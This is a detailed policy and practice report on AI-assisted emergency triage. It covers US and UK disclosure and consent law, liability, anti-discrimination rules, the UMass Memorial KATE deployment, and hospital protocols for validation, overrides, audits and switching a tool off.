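The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188* (SB 1188), in force since September 2025, covers practitioners who use AI for diagnostic purposes, including recommendations on a diagnosis or course of treatment based on the patient's medical record. Practitioners must tell their patients that they use AI, and must follow Texas Medical Board standards when reviewing every record it creates. They must also stay within their license "regardless of the use of artificial intelligence", so using AI does not allow a nurse to make a diagnosis that the nurse's license does not cover.

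The law doesn't define artificial intelligence, specify the form of the disclosure, set a deadline or make an exception for emergencies.

Whether the Texas disclosure law covers triage depends on what the tool displays. A suggested triage level of 2 names no disease, so a hospital could argue that the nurse is not using AI for diagnosis. That argument is much weaker if a language model adds that the patient may have a ruptured ectopic pregnancy. Displaying a generated rationale could therefore require notifying the patient, even if displaying a triage level alone might not.

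### Chest pain, awake and unconscious

Suppose a man arrives with chest pain, and a language model suggests triage level 2 to the nurse because he may be having a heart attack. No Texas court appears to have applied either law to such a case, so the table is based on the text of the laws, using the broad reading of HB 149.

| | Awake and able to decide | Unconscious |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to treat | Needed | Emergency exception, if nobody can decide for him in time |
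| HB 149 notice | By the end of the day, or as soon as reasonably possible if this is an emergency | To him or his representative, as soon as reasonably possible |
| SB 1188 notice | Required, with no deadline | Required, with no deadline and no mention of a representative |
| Permission to use the AI | Not required | Not required |

HB 149's disclosure section does not define "emergency", but chest pain that might be a heart attack surely qualifies. Even then, the emergency does not justify much delay in disclosure to a man who is awake. Staff could hand him a short notice while a nurse attaches the electrodes for a heart tracing, without holding up his care. If he is too distressed to read it, they can give it to him an hour later.

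If the unconscious man wakes two days later in intensive care, a notice can no longer affect his triage, but it might help him ask what happened or make a complaint.

Software has interpreted heart tracings for decades, and clinicians do not usually mention it. If the legal definition of AI covers some of that software, hospitals will have many tools to disclose. The easiest solution is to give patients one general notice covering all of them, but the man would learn almost nothing from it about how the hospital decided his place in line.

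### California accepts review in place of notice

California's Assembly Bill 3030 applies to hospitals, clinics and physicians' offices that use generative AI to communicate with patients about their health. Each message must carry a disclaimer and instructions for reaching a person, according to the text in AGORA's *California Assembly Bill 3030* (2024). In an online chat, the disclaimer must stay visible throughout. Neither is required if a licensed provider has "read and reviewed" the communication.

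This assumes that patients need a warning mainly when no professional has checked the message. Patients avoid a disclaimer on every letter, and hospitals have a reason to have clinicians review AI-written messages. However, the law sets no standard for the review, so a hurried approval may satisfy it even if the nurse misses an error. The patient might be the only person who knows that a message leaves out an important symptom, but would have no warning to check for omissions.

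AB 3030 also leaves out most of the AI that affects triage. An analysis on LexBlog explains that the law covers newly created content, not predictions from existing data. It also applies only to communications with patients, which excludes advice to nurses.

| Use of AI | Texas HB 149 | Texas SB 1188 | California AB 3030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score suggests a level to the nurse | Notice, on the broad reading | Unclear | No notice |
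| Language model suggests a level and a possible diagnosis to the nurse | Notice, on the broad reading | Notice | No notice |
| Hospital chatbot questions the patient | Notice | Notice if a practitioner uses its output for diagnosis | Disclaimer throughout, and a way to reach a person |
| Language model drafts discharge advice that a nurse reviews | Notice, on the broad reading | Depends on the advice | No notice |

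AB 3030 might not apply to an automated text telling a patient to expect a two-hour wait, even if no one reviewed it, because the law excludes administrative matters such as scheduling. The law also does not cover advice from ChatGPT Health to someone at home, because OpenAI is not a hospital, clinic or physician's office.

### Enforcement and federal pre-emption

Patients cannot sue under HB 149, but they can complain to the Texas attorney general, who can then demand a description of the tool's purpose, training data, performance measures and known limitations. Patients have no right to see that description.

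Before suing, the attorney general must give the provider written notice and 60 days to fix the violation. The provider avoids the lawsuit if it fixes the violation in that time, documents the fix and changes its policies. Otherwise, the penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the court considers curable and $80,000 to $200,000 for one it considers incurable, with daily penalties for continuing violations. A hospital that has notified no patients for a year might therefore avoid a penalty by posting a notice within the 60 days, unless the attorney general shows that the missed notices cannot be cured.

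SB 1188 has no such grace period. Its penalties reach $5,000 for a negligent violation, $25,000 for a deliberate one, and $250,000 if the violator knowingly used health information for financial gain. Licensing agencies can discipline a provider after three violations.

There seems to be no public case yet against a health care provider under HB 149. Texas has instead used older consumer protection laws against AI companies. It sued OpenAI in October 2026 over the company's safety claims and alleged harm to minors (Kite, 2026, *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors*). It had earlier settled with a company that sold generative AI to health care providers, over allegedly misleading claims about accuracy (HIPAA Journal, *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*). Those cases concern what companies promise and don't resolve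 what a hospital must tell a patient.

The diagnosis and AI-message rules had not changed by May 2026, according to Counsel Stack's *Artificial Intelligence in Electronic Health Record* (2026) and *California § 1339.75* (2024). The Texas Legislature holds regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, so it can next revise both Texas laws in January 2027.

Federal law could also override these state rules (pre-emption). When the governor of Texas signed HB 149, he instructed state agencies to protect federal funding if Congress later barred states from enforcing AI rules. Congress has not passed such a ban. The governor's statement appears with the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025). Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes an executive order from December 2025, a White House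 framework and a proposed policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission, none of which is a statute.

The leading bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would limit new state obligations on AI developers but preserve state rules for organizations that deploy AI. The Texas notice duties apply to providers and practitioners, so they would probably remain in force if the bill passed. A hospital should not stop giving notices in the expectation that the federal government will soon abolish the duty.

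### Telling, asking and refusing

A special notice makes little sense if AI is just another clinical instrument. The philosopher Hatherley rejects four arguments for a duty to disclose its use, based on risk, patients' rights, materiality and autonomy. He adds that mandatory disclosure could harm patients by helping others avoid accountability. For example, a hospital might answer a complaint about a bad tool by saying it had told the patient about it.

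Stein, Udaiyar and colleagues (2026), in *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency*, reply that AI differs from a colleague's opinion or an ordinary reference tool because it is harder to explain, its benefits are less consistently proven, it usually prompts an action, and it appears without the clinician asking for it. These differences are partly matters of degree, since a simple alarm also prompts action without being requested. But all of them apply to a language model's triage suggestion, and the lack of proven benefit is especially relevant because no live trial has yet shown that such a model makes triage safer.

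Weak evidence is also a reason not to use the tool at all. Spector-Bagdady and London argue that consent cannot make it acceptable to use AI that a physician has good reason to believe is faulty. Patients cannot judge how well a model was validated, and someone with chest pain has little chance to look for another hospital. The hospital must establish that the tool is safe before it considers what to tell patients.

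Michelle Mello, Danton Char and a colleague at Stanford proposed a middle course in a 2025 article, summarized in Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025). Whether to ask for patients' consent, tell them or do neither depends, according to Mello in *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, on the risk of physical harm, including how likely an error is to reach the patient, and on whether the patient has a meaningful opportunity to act on the information, by opting out or changing their behavior. Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care* reports that telling patients about every tool would be impractical and could overwhelm them.

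Triage carries a serious risk of harm, and patients can help reduce it even if they cannot opt out. Mello's slides include a hypothetical patient, Mr. Park, who dies of sepsis after an AI monitor fails to raise an alert, partly because his usual vital signs are abnormal. He might have survived if a notice had explained that the software can miss people with unusual readings and asked him or his family to report any change, whereas a notice saying only that the hospital uses AI would probably not have saved him.

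A useful notice in the waiting room could therefore read: "Software helps us decide who needs care first. It can be wrong. Tell a nurse if you feel worse or if we have missed something." Mello also recommends disclosing how the tool works, why the organization believes it improves care and how it monitors performance. Few people with chest pain will read all that, so the hospital could put it on a linked page for patients and families who want it.

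Stein and colleagues would go further for some tools. They propose disclosure for low-risk AI, simple agreement ("assent") for intermediate-risk AI, and full informed consent for high-risk AI, including tools that clinicians tend to follow without enough scrutiny. A triage tool on a crowded night could easily fall into the high-risk group, and the nurse would then need to obtain full informed consent with very little time to do it. The patients they interviewed wanted to hear about AI well before an emergency, which an emergency department can rarely arrange. Rose, whom Kusterbeck interviewed about guidance on AI and consent, also favors involving patients more as risk rises but warns that formal consent can interfere with good care in some settings.

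A right to refuse is more practical than a consent form. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* recommends respecting a patient's refusal when a clinically reasonable alternative exists and refusal would not cause unjustified delay or worse care. In triage, the alternative is for a nurse to apply the ESI without the tool. This might take no longer than usual if the software lets the nurse turn off the suggestion and nurses have stayed in practice at triaging without it.

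However, each patient's triage level affects how long others wait. Spector-Bagdady and London cite the principle that a right to choose is stronger the less the choice affects other people. They class automated sepsis warnings as part of the care environment, which patients typically cannot opt out of. A triage score resembles those warnings when it runs automatically for everyone. A fair compromise would be to let patients refuse the score and have a nurse assign their level without it, but not to let them choose their level or move ahead in line.

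### What patients say they want

Surveys of the US public show clearer support for notifying patients about AI than for giving them a right to opt out. Mello and colleagues report that 63% of adults said it was "very true" that they would want to be notified about AI in their care. About 60% said they would be uncomfortable with their physician relying on AI, and only a third trusted health care systems to use it responsibly.

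Stein and colleagues surveyed 21 members of patient and family advisory councils at nine hospital sites in one US network. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), average agreement was 4.48 that all patients should be informed about AI in their care, but only 3.33 that patients should be able to opt out and 1.38 that AI should have sole responsibility for treatment decisions. The sample was small, 20 of the 21 members were White, and 17 had at least a bachelor's degree. Staff may be more likely to underestimate how urgently Black and Spanish-speaking patients need care, and these patients could have different views about being informed and opting out.

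Some patients see no need for a notice. In *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, one patient said of the physician, "It's his tool, he doesn't need to tell me," but another wanted to know whether AI had influenced the physician's opinion. A short notice with a link suits both, because the first patient can ignore it.

None of these studies asked people who were waiting in an emergency department. Someone who wants to be told about AI when answering a survey at home may care much more about the length of the wait when in pain. A hospital could ask patients shortly after their visit whether they noticed the disclosure, understood it and did anything because of it.

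### When a triage study needs consent

Neither Texas law settles whether a hospital can include patients in a study of its triage tool. The main federal rules for research on people, known as the Common Rule, define research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. They apply to federally funded studies, and many hospitals follow them for other studies too. An ethics committee called an institutional review board decides whether researchers must ask each participant for consent.

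The board can waive consent if a study poses no more than minimal risk, the researchers could not practicably do it without the waiver, and the waiver would not harm patients' rights or welfare. If the researchers use identifiable records, they must also show that they could not practicably do the study without them. Most studies of old triage records can meet these conditions, because the patients' care is over and the main risk is a breach of privacy.

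Waiving consent is different from waiving the signature on a consent form. Stein and colleagues' review board let them interview people without signed forms, but participants received an information sheet and chose whether to take part.

A live trial is harder to judge. A trial that randomized shifts, like the one outlined earlier, would need about 90,000 visits. If each consent conversation took five minutes, staff would spend 7,500 hours on them. Requiring consent would also exclude many of the sickest patients, who are the most important to study. These are strong reasons to think individual consent is impracticable, but they do not show that the trial's risk is minimal.

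The board would need to consider how often the model under-triages and whether nurses are likely to follow its mistakes. A design in which nurses record their own triage level before seeing the model's would be easier to approve than one in which the model's level takes effect automatically. Deliberately showing nurses wrong levels for real patients would be very hard to justify, which may be why such experiments use written cases or simulations, where the clinicians are the participants.

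If the tool is a medical device, the FDA's rules on clinical studies can apply as well, whoever pays for the research. Since January 2024, those rules have also let institutional review boards waive consent for minimal-risk studies.

When a study carries more than minimal risk, researchers normally need consent from the patient or a legal representative. An exception for emergency research allows some studies of people who cannot consent, but only if they are in a life-threatening situation for which available treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, the study offers them a prospect of direct benefit, and treatment has to begin before a representative could feasibly consent. The researchers must also consult the community and publicize the study in advance.

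That exception was designed for studies such as trials of treatments for cardiac arrest. It doesn't fit triage software well, because most patients at the triage desk can talk and nurses already have a usable triage method. A hospital could not use it to enroll the woman with abdominal pain just because her visit turned out to be an emergency.

Many evaluations, such as the before-and-after study of TriageGO at Yale, avoid these questions because hospitals run them as quality improvement. A project that aims to improve care at a particular hospital, rather than to produce general knowledge, usually falls outside the Common Rule, even if staff later publish the results. This lets hospitals check their own performance without asking every patient to sign a form. But calling a device study quality improvement does not necessarily exempt it from the FDA's rules.

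The distinction can also discourage hospitals from gathering good evidence. A hospital may need no research consent to give every nurse an untested triage tool. If it instead gives the tool to half the shifts at random, to learn whether it works, it may face a long review, even though the first approach is no safer for patients. A review board can reduce this imbalance by comparing the risks of a trial with those of introducing the tool without one.

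A waiver of research consent would not remove the duty to give notice in Texas. On the broad reading of HB 149, patients seen during the shifts that used the model would still have to be told about it, even though nobody had asked them to join the trial.

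## Hospital protocols for running an AI triage tool

A US hospital can often introduce a triage tool as an ordinary change in practice, without taking the plan to a review board. The hospital's protocol then has to specify who sees the tool's output, what the nurse does with it and when staff turn the tool off.

In February 2023, UMass Memorial Medical Center in Worcester, Massachusetts, began using KATE, Mednition's machine-learning tool, to check the ESI levels its nurses assign. It was the first US level-one trauma center (a hospital equipped for the most severe injuries) to do so, according to Worcester Business Journal's *Since becoming first in nation to implement new emergency room AI program*.

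### An alert only when KATE disagrees

The nurse assesses the patient and chooses a triage level as usual. Meanwhile, KATE calculates a separate level from the triage entries, the nurse's notes and the patient's earlier medical record. The nurse gets an alert with the relevant information only if the two levels differ, and then decides whether to change the level.

Ken Shanahan, who directs emergency nursing and related services at the hospital, gives the example of a patient with a fever who does not mention having a weakened immune system. KATE can find that in the record. It can also catch typing errors, such as a heart rate of 18 that is really the breathing rate. The nurse may also have information that KATE lacks. A patient with a fast heart rate might explain that hospitals make them anxious, and the nurse might keep the original triage level. But nurses could accept that explanation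 too easily, since a patient who is bleeding internally can also be anxious.

This design keeps the nurse's first judgment independent, unlike TriageGO, which displays its suggestion before the nurse chooses. The design also helps patients with existing records more than patients new to the hospital, who have no record there for KATE to search. The woman with abdominal pain, for example, would benefit if her record mentioned an earlier ectopic pregnancy.

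### What the hospital promised its nurses

The nurses feared that managers would use the alerts to punish mistakes. Experienced nurses also worried about inaccurate alerts and their legal liability, according to TechTarget's *Using AI to support nurses managing ED triage*. Managers worked with the Massachusetts Nurses Association and its local bargaining committee, and told nurses they would have the final say and would not get into trouble for overriding KATE. Becker's Hospital Review's *Facing ED headwinds, UMass Memorial found relief in triage overhaul* adds that the hospital involved the union early.

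All three articles rely on Shanahan's account of these talks, so they give the hospital's view and not the union's. The promise still matters for safety as well as labor relations. A nurse who expects managers to count every disagreement has a reason to accept alerts that seem wrong, and the override then no longer works as a safeguard.

The software records every time a nurse disagrees with it, and a manager's spoken assurance that these records won't be used for discipline may not last after that manager leaves. A protocol should therefore specify who can see results for a named nurse and for what purpose. It can allow individual feedback and training while ruling out discipline for a good-faith override.

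The hospital also liked KATE because nurses did not have to learn a new system, which suited a department that was losing staff. Nurses need little training to read an alert, but they still need to learn which kinds of patient the tool tends to get wrong.

### Results the hospital reports

Shanahan said the accuracy of the hospital's ESI levels rose from 55% to 65% in about 18 months, and later put it at 65% to 70%. These are the hospital's own figures, with no comparison group. The hospital also updated its ESI and ran other improvement projects during this time, so KATE may not have caused all of the increase.

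None of the three articles explains who judged which triage level was correct. If the reviewers knew KATE's level or treated it as the standard, nurses could have raised their measured accuracy simply by accepting alerts.

The hospital also reports that fewer patients left without being seen and that staff filed fewer safety reports about triage. The drop in safety reports could mean that staff made fewer errors or just that they reported fewer. An internal review found that KATE could have flagged sepsis patients an hour earlier than the usual process, but this doesn't show that nurses treated them sooner.

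Two incidents helped win over the staff. On its first day, KATE flagged the same triage error that had led to an earlier safety investigation, and the nurse corrected the level. Within the first few weeks, another nurse disagreed with KATE about how ill a patient was, and the patient had a seizure about 20 minutes later. Both incidents suggest that an alert can matter, but people are less likely to remember the alerts that nurses rightly ignored.

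In April 2025, UMass Memorial Health announced that it was extending KATE to five more emergency departments, for a total of seven. It says the tool reduces alert fatigue but gives no figures.

Before adopting KATE in mid-2024, Inspira Health found that its nurses had under-triaged 23.2% of all visits and 51.1% of high-risk ones (Becker's Hospital Review). The first figure is seven times the 3.3% that researchers found at Kaiser Permanente. Differences in definition could easily explain much of that gap, so a hospital needs to define under-triage in writing before it starts measuring.

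### Joint Commission guidance and certification

The Joint Commission is a nonprofit that accredits US hospitals. In September 2025, it issued guidance with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of health care organizations and technology companies. The guidance, *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, covers seven areas, including governance, privacy, and staff training.

The most useful guidance for triage covers the vendor and monitoring. A hospital should ask how the vendor tested the tool and whether the vendor will validate it on a representative local sample. Checks should be more frequent for tools that drive clinical decisions than for administrative tools, and the hospital should find out about updates that might require an extra check. It should also confidentially report harm and near misses involving AI to an independent organization that can spot patterns across hospitals.

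The guidance also recommends asking vendors for a model card, which matters more now that the federal requirement for record systems is ending. The guidance does not set rules for silent trials, overrides or switching a tool off, so a hospital that follows it fully could still leave a triage nurse unsure what to do with an alert.

In June 2026, the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification based on this work (Digital Health Insights, *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification*, 2026). CHAI had published more detailed playbooks the week before. The certification assesses the organization and does not validate individual AI products (Healthcare Innovation, *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*), so patients can conclude that a certified health system has a process for checking its AI, but not that any particular tool is accurate.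 In July, Hackensack Meridian Health (2026) in New Jersey became the first health system to earn it.

### The NHS hazard log

England's National Health Service (NHS) has a more concrete standard, DCB0160, for organizations that deploy health software. A companion standard, DCB0129, covers manufacturers. Under DCB0160, the organization keeps a hazard log, which lists the ways the software could harm patients, and a safety case report, which contains the argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. A clinical safety officer, who must be a registered health professional with suitable training, manages this work. According to the consultancy 8fold Governance, the documents stay in use until the organization retires the software, and staff must consider the safety effects of each new version.

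A hazard log for a tool like KATE might include these entries, which are invented for illustration:

| Hazard | Possible cause | Control | Check on the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruptured ectopic pregnancy stays at level 3 | Nobody recorded the date of the last period | Required pregnancy field for abdominal pain | Monthly count of blank fields |
| Nurse takes the lack of an alert as agreement | The tool has stopped receiving data | Status light on the triage screen | Test patient every shift |
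| Nurse moves a level 2 patient to level 3 after a wrong alert | The tool gives too little weight to a danger sign | Second nurse confirms any move out of level 2 | Weekly review of those moves |

The last column is the most valuable, because a control that nobody checks may exist only on paper.

NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* (2018) is the current version of DCB0160. It covers urgent and emergency care, and the NHS listed it as active in July 2026. Organizations must "have regard to" it, a weaker duty than having to comply. Recent legislation allows stricter duties, but NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that these are likely to come only with future versions. A consultation on revising both standards closed on September 11, 2026.

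Focus group participants in that review called AI governance a critical gap and considered the current ways of enforcing the standards insufficient. EMJ's *Digital Clinical Safety Gaps In NHS* describes a 2026 study by Roy-Highley and colleagues on why compliance is low. Some organizations have gone further than the standards require. For example, RDaSH, an NHS trust in northern England, has added requirements for clinical decision support to its written safety system.

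### The US rule against discriminatory tools

The US federal rule *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* (45 CFR 92.210, 2024) applies to health programs that receive federal funds, which include most hospitals. They must not use such tools to discriminate by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability. They must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use any of these characteristics as inputs and to reduce each tool's risk of discrimination. Hospitals had until May 1, 2025 to comply, according to the American College of Radiology.

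TriageGO uses age and sex, so a hospital would have to include it. Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care* points out that the rule also covers paper tools such as triage flowcharts. The rule therefore seems to cover the ordinary ESI, whose vital-sign limits depend on the patient's age, so a hospital could not avoid the duty by going back to triage without AI.

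It is harder to tell which of the six characteristics a language model uses, because one patient's note may mention an interpreter and the next may not. The safest course is to assume that it uses all six and to test it by changing one phrase at a time, as Aljohani and colleagues did.

Under the rule, a hospital has no specific duty to identify and reduce the risk of racial discrimination from a tool that doesn't use race as an input, even if the tool has learned unequal treatment from past admissions. The general ban on discrimination still applies.

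In October 2025, a federal court struck down the parts of the wider 2024 regulation that concerned gender identity. The other provisions, including this rule, remain in force, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026). HHS, the US health department, says it will keep enforcing protections based on race, age and disability.

In July 2026, HHS ended liability for unintended unequal effects under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race, color and national origin. LeadingAge, an association of aging-services providers, notes that the change is limited to Title VI. The change does not repeal section 92.210, but it leaves real doubt about how hard HHS would pursue a case over a triage tool that unintentionally disadvantaged Black patients. HHS will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intentional discrimination, so hospitals have both a legal and a medical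 reason to investigate them.

### Physicians, nurses and the duty to screen

Emergency physicians and nurses have different ideas about who should be in charge. The American College of Emergency Physicians (ACEP) *Statement of Principles* (2026), which several emergency medicine organizations endorsed in July, calls for physicians to keep authority over patient care and to lead AI governance. It also recommends independent validation, and calls for physicians to be trained before a hospital deploys a tool, but it does not mention nurses.

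*Emergency Department Triage* (2025), a joint statement by the American College of Emergency Physicians and the Emergency Nurses Association, describes triage as "primarily a nurse-led process". A committee of only physicians would be choosing a tool its members rarely use. Triage nurses should have a vote on which tool the hospital buys and on the rules for overriding it.

The joint statement limits how a hospital could use a chatbot at the desk, although it doesn't discuss AI. Under the statement, nurses should ask only what they need to set priorities, and other questions should not delay the medical screening exam. A chatbot that asked each patient ten rounds of questions could easily break that rule.

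Under the Emergency Medical Treatment and Labor Act (EMTALA) of 1986, a hospital that takes part in Medicare and has an emergency department must offer a screening exam to anyone who comes there asking for care, whether or not they can pay. The exam is meant to find out whether the person has an emergency medical condition. If they do, the hospital must stabilize them or arrange a proper transfer.

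A triage level does not fulfill this duty, because it determines only the order in which patients are seen. A patient at level 5 is still entitled to the exam, and a hospital would break the law if it sent that patient home without it because software rated the problem as minor. The hospital must also have formally designated the person who performs the exam as qualified. Some hospitals designate certain nurses, but software cannot fill the role.

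A wrong level can still undermine the duty in practice. If the nurse assigns level 4 to the woman with abdominal pain because of the tool's output, the patient may leave after three hours before anyone has examined her. The protocol should have staff recheck waiting patients and call anyone who leaves with abnormal vital signs.

### Who answers for a wrong level

No US statute appears to assign liability for AI triage levels specifically, so a court would probably apply ordinary negligence law, which varies by state. The court would ask whether the nurse acted as a reasonably careful triage nurse would have.

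Suppose the nurse first chooses level 2 for the woman with abdominal pain, then accepts an alert suggesting level 3, and her bleeding is treated too late. The alert does not give the nurse a complete defense, because a careful nurse would have noticed a heart rate of 120 and a blood pressure of 92/50. The hospital is normally liable for the negligence of nurses it employs. It may also be directly at fault if it never tested the tool or ignored earlier errors.

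A claim against the vendor is less certain. Courts have not settled when software counts as a product under product liability law, and vendors can point to instructions like Radiometer's, which make the nurse responsible for the final triage level.

Nurses are more exposed to lawsuits and discipline when they reject a correct suggestion, as seems to have happened before the seizure in Worcester, than when they reject a wrong one and assign the right level. After a correct suggestion is rejected, the log may contain both the warning and the nurse's click dismissing it. Rejecting an alert is not negligent in itself, but such a record can make nurses feel safer agreeing with the tool even when they have good reason not to. UMass Memorial's promise protects nurses from discipline by the hospital, but not from a patient's lawsuit or action by the state licensing board.

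ACEP endorses "shared accountability" among clinicians, vendors and institutions but does not propose how to share it. A hospital's contract can make the vendor pay for harm from software defects, and its protocol can commit the hospital to defending any nurse who followed the rules.

### Silent trial and local validation

In a silent trial, the tool runs on real patients as they arrive, but nobody treating them sees the output. The hospital can discover, without risk to patients, that the blood pressure field is arriving empty or that the tool's triage level appears only after the nurse has moved on. It can also count how many alerts the tool would have raised, so that it knows the workload before nurses start receiving them. For example, if the tool disagrees with the nurses on 30% of 200 daily visits, they will get 60 alerts a day.

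The same data can also be used to validate the tool locally. Reviewers who have not seen the tool's triage levels assign their own to a sample of visits, and the hospital compares the tool's levels with theirs and with what happened to the patients. The hospital should write down what results it would accept before looking at any, because once it has paid for a tool, it will be tempted to find the performance good enough.

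Critical patients are rare, so the trial has to last long enough to include a useful number of them. If 2% of those 200 daily visits are critical, the hospital will see 100 such patients in 25 days. If the tool flags 80 of them, its true sensitivity is probably between 71% and 87%. If only 20 of the 100 are over 80 years old and the tool flags 16, the likely range for that group is 58% to 92%. A month is enough to detect a tool that fails badly, but not to show that a tool is safe for older patients.

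A silent trial cannot show how nurses will react to the alerts. The hospital should therefore start with a few trained nurses or one site, and have a senior nurse review each changed triage level on the same day.

### Keeping the model version fixed

Validation results apply only to the version the hospital tested. The contract should require the vendor to give the hospital advance notice of any change to the model and time to test it. For a language model, the version includes the prompt, the settings and any guidelines or past cases the system looks up, since a change to any of them could alter the triage levels.

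A practical test is to keep about 1,000 past cases and run every new version on them. Comparing overall accuracy is not enough. If the old and new versions each get 100 cases wrong, with no overlap, both are 90% accurate but they assign different levels to 200 patients. Nurses who had learned the old version's weaknesses would then be watching for the wrong errors. A clinician should read every case that the new version moves from level 1 or 2 to a less urgent level.

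The hospital should also avoid changing its triage method while it introduces the tool. UMass Memorial updated its ESI while introducing KATE, which is one reason nobody can say how much of the improvement came from KATE.

### Overrides and escalation

Review raises accuracy only if nurses reject wrong suggestions far more often than right ones, so a protocol should not set a target for overrides. It should make accepting and rejecting a suggestion equally easy. If accepting takes one click and rejecting takes a written paragraph, nurses on a busy night will accept the suggestion.

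A hospital needs different rules for suggestions that raise a patient's urgency and suggestions that lower it. When the tool suggests a more urgent level, the nurse could keep the original level by choosing a short reason, such as "explained by exam". When the tool suggests moving a patient from level 1 or 2 to a less urgent level, a second nurse could confirm the change. The confirmation rule will cause some over-triage, so the hospital needs to count the extra patients it sends to the treatment area.

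If the tool suggests level 1 or 2 and the nurse still disagrees after rechecking the patient, the charge nurse or a physician could decide the level within five minutes. Until then, staff would treat the patient as level 2. Those who write this rule should use the silent trial to estimate how many such cases to expect, because staff can manage ten a day but will start to ignore the rule at 50.

A protocol should also remove reasons to enter a false triage level. At UMass Memorial, Shanahan says, some nurses used to give sicker patients a less urgent level so they could see a clinician sooner in a rapid flow area. He credits KATE with ending this. But the nurses were trying to solve a real problem, because the triage level also determined where the patient went. Recording urgency and destination in separate fields would let a nurse send a patient to the faster area without misstating how sick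 they were.

### When the tool is down

KATE shows nothing when it agrees with the nurse's triage level, so a breakdown is easy to mistake for agreement. A visible status light would solve part of this problem. Staff could also enter a made-up patient at the start of each shift, with a triage level that should trigger an alert.

When the tool fails, nurses go back to the ESI alone, and the protocol should name the person who tells them to do so. Someone also has to decide whether to recheck patients triaged during the failure who are still waiting. Running one planned shift a month without the tool would keep nurses in practice and show whether their own accuracy was slipping.

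### How many cases an audit needs

An audit checks whether triage has become less safe since the tool arrived. Small audits are poor at this. Suppose reviewers find that nurses under-triaged 4% of patients before the change, and the hospital wants to know if the rate rises to 6%. The usual formula for the number of cases to review in each period is:

cases = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

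Here p₁ is 0.04 and p₂ is 0.06. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance (the "power") of detecting a real rise of that size. The result is 7.84 × 0.0948 ÷ 0.0004, or about 1,860 cases each before and after the change.

| Under-triage rises from 4% to | Cases to review in each period |
|---|---|
| 5% | About 6,700 |
| 6% | About 1,860 |
| 8% | About 550 |

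At five minutes a case, 1,860 reviews take 155 hours. A hospital that reviewed 20 cases a week would need 93 weeks to finish the second period. If the rate had risen to 6%, a department with 200 visits a day would have under-triaged about 2,600 additional patients by then. A hospital that knows its earlier rate very precisely from years of audits needs only about 850 new cases.

The calculation covers all patients together. A group that makes up a tenth of visits would supply only 186 of the 1,860 cases, far too few to detect the same rise. Reviewers therefore need to sample extra cases from smaller groups, such as patients who need an interpreter. They should also compare the same season from both periods.

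A faster check is to review every patient triaged at level 3, 4 or 5 who goes to intensive care or emergency surgery within a day. In the same department, if 2% of patients are critical and nurses under-triage a fifth of those, the check would find about 24 patients a month. That count would normally vary by about five by chance, so 36 in one month would justify an immediate investigation. This check misses patients who were harmed without becoming critical, so it should supplement the random sample.

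KATE's design gives auditors one piece of information that TriageGO's does not, the level the nurse chose before seeing any suggestion. With it, they can tell how an under-triaged patient came to have the wrong final level:

| Nurse's first level | Tool's level | What went wrong | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Not urgent enough | The alert misled the nurse | Fix or restrict the tool |
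| Not urgent enough | Right | The nurse rejected a correct alert | Improve the alert or training |
| Not urgent enough | Same as the nurse's | No alert appeared | Look for a shared blind spot |

Hospitals can reduce review as evidence builds up. For example, a senior nurse could check every changed triage level at first and later only a weekly sample. Hospitals should base the switch to sampling on the number of critical patients reviewed, because 100 ordinary visits might include only two such patients. They should reduce only the senior nurse's second check, never the triage nurse's own assessment.

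### When to switch it off

Some failures call for switching the tool off at once. If it shows one patient's data beside another's name, or changes its behavior after an unannounced update, the charge nurse should be able to turn it off without asking a manager. The protocol has to name someone with that power on every shift.

Hospitals should be slower to suspend the tool over audit results. If a hospital tests for a change every month at the 5% threshold, it has about a one-in-four chance of at least one false alarm of rising under-triage in a year. It could therefore double the number of cases it reviews after a first warning and suspend the tool after a second. Under-triage may also rise for other reasons, such as crowding or a group of new nurses. Suspending a tool that was catching errors would then make triage worse.

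A hospital should not wait for a statistical test before acting on repeated errors with one dangerous condition. ChatGPT Health under-triaged the same asthma patient almost every time. A hospital that found such a pattern after two or three cases would have enough reason to turn the tool off for breathing problems alone, if the software allows this, and warn nurses the same day. Before turning it back on, the hospital should run the corrected version on its saved cases and then silently on new patients.
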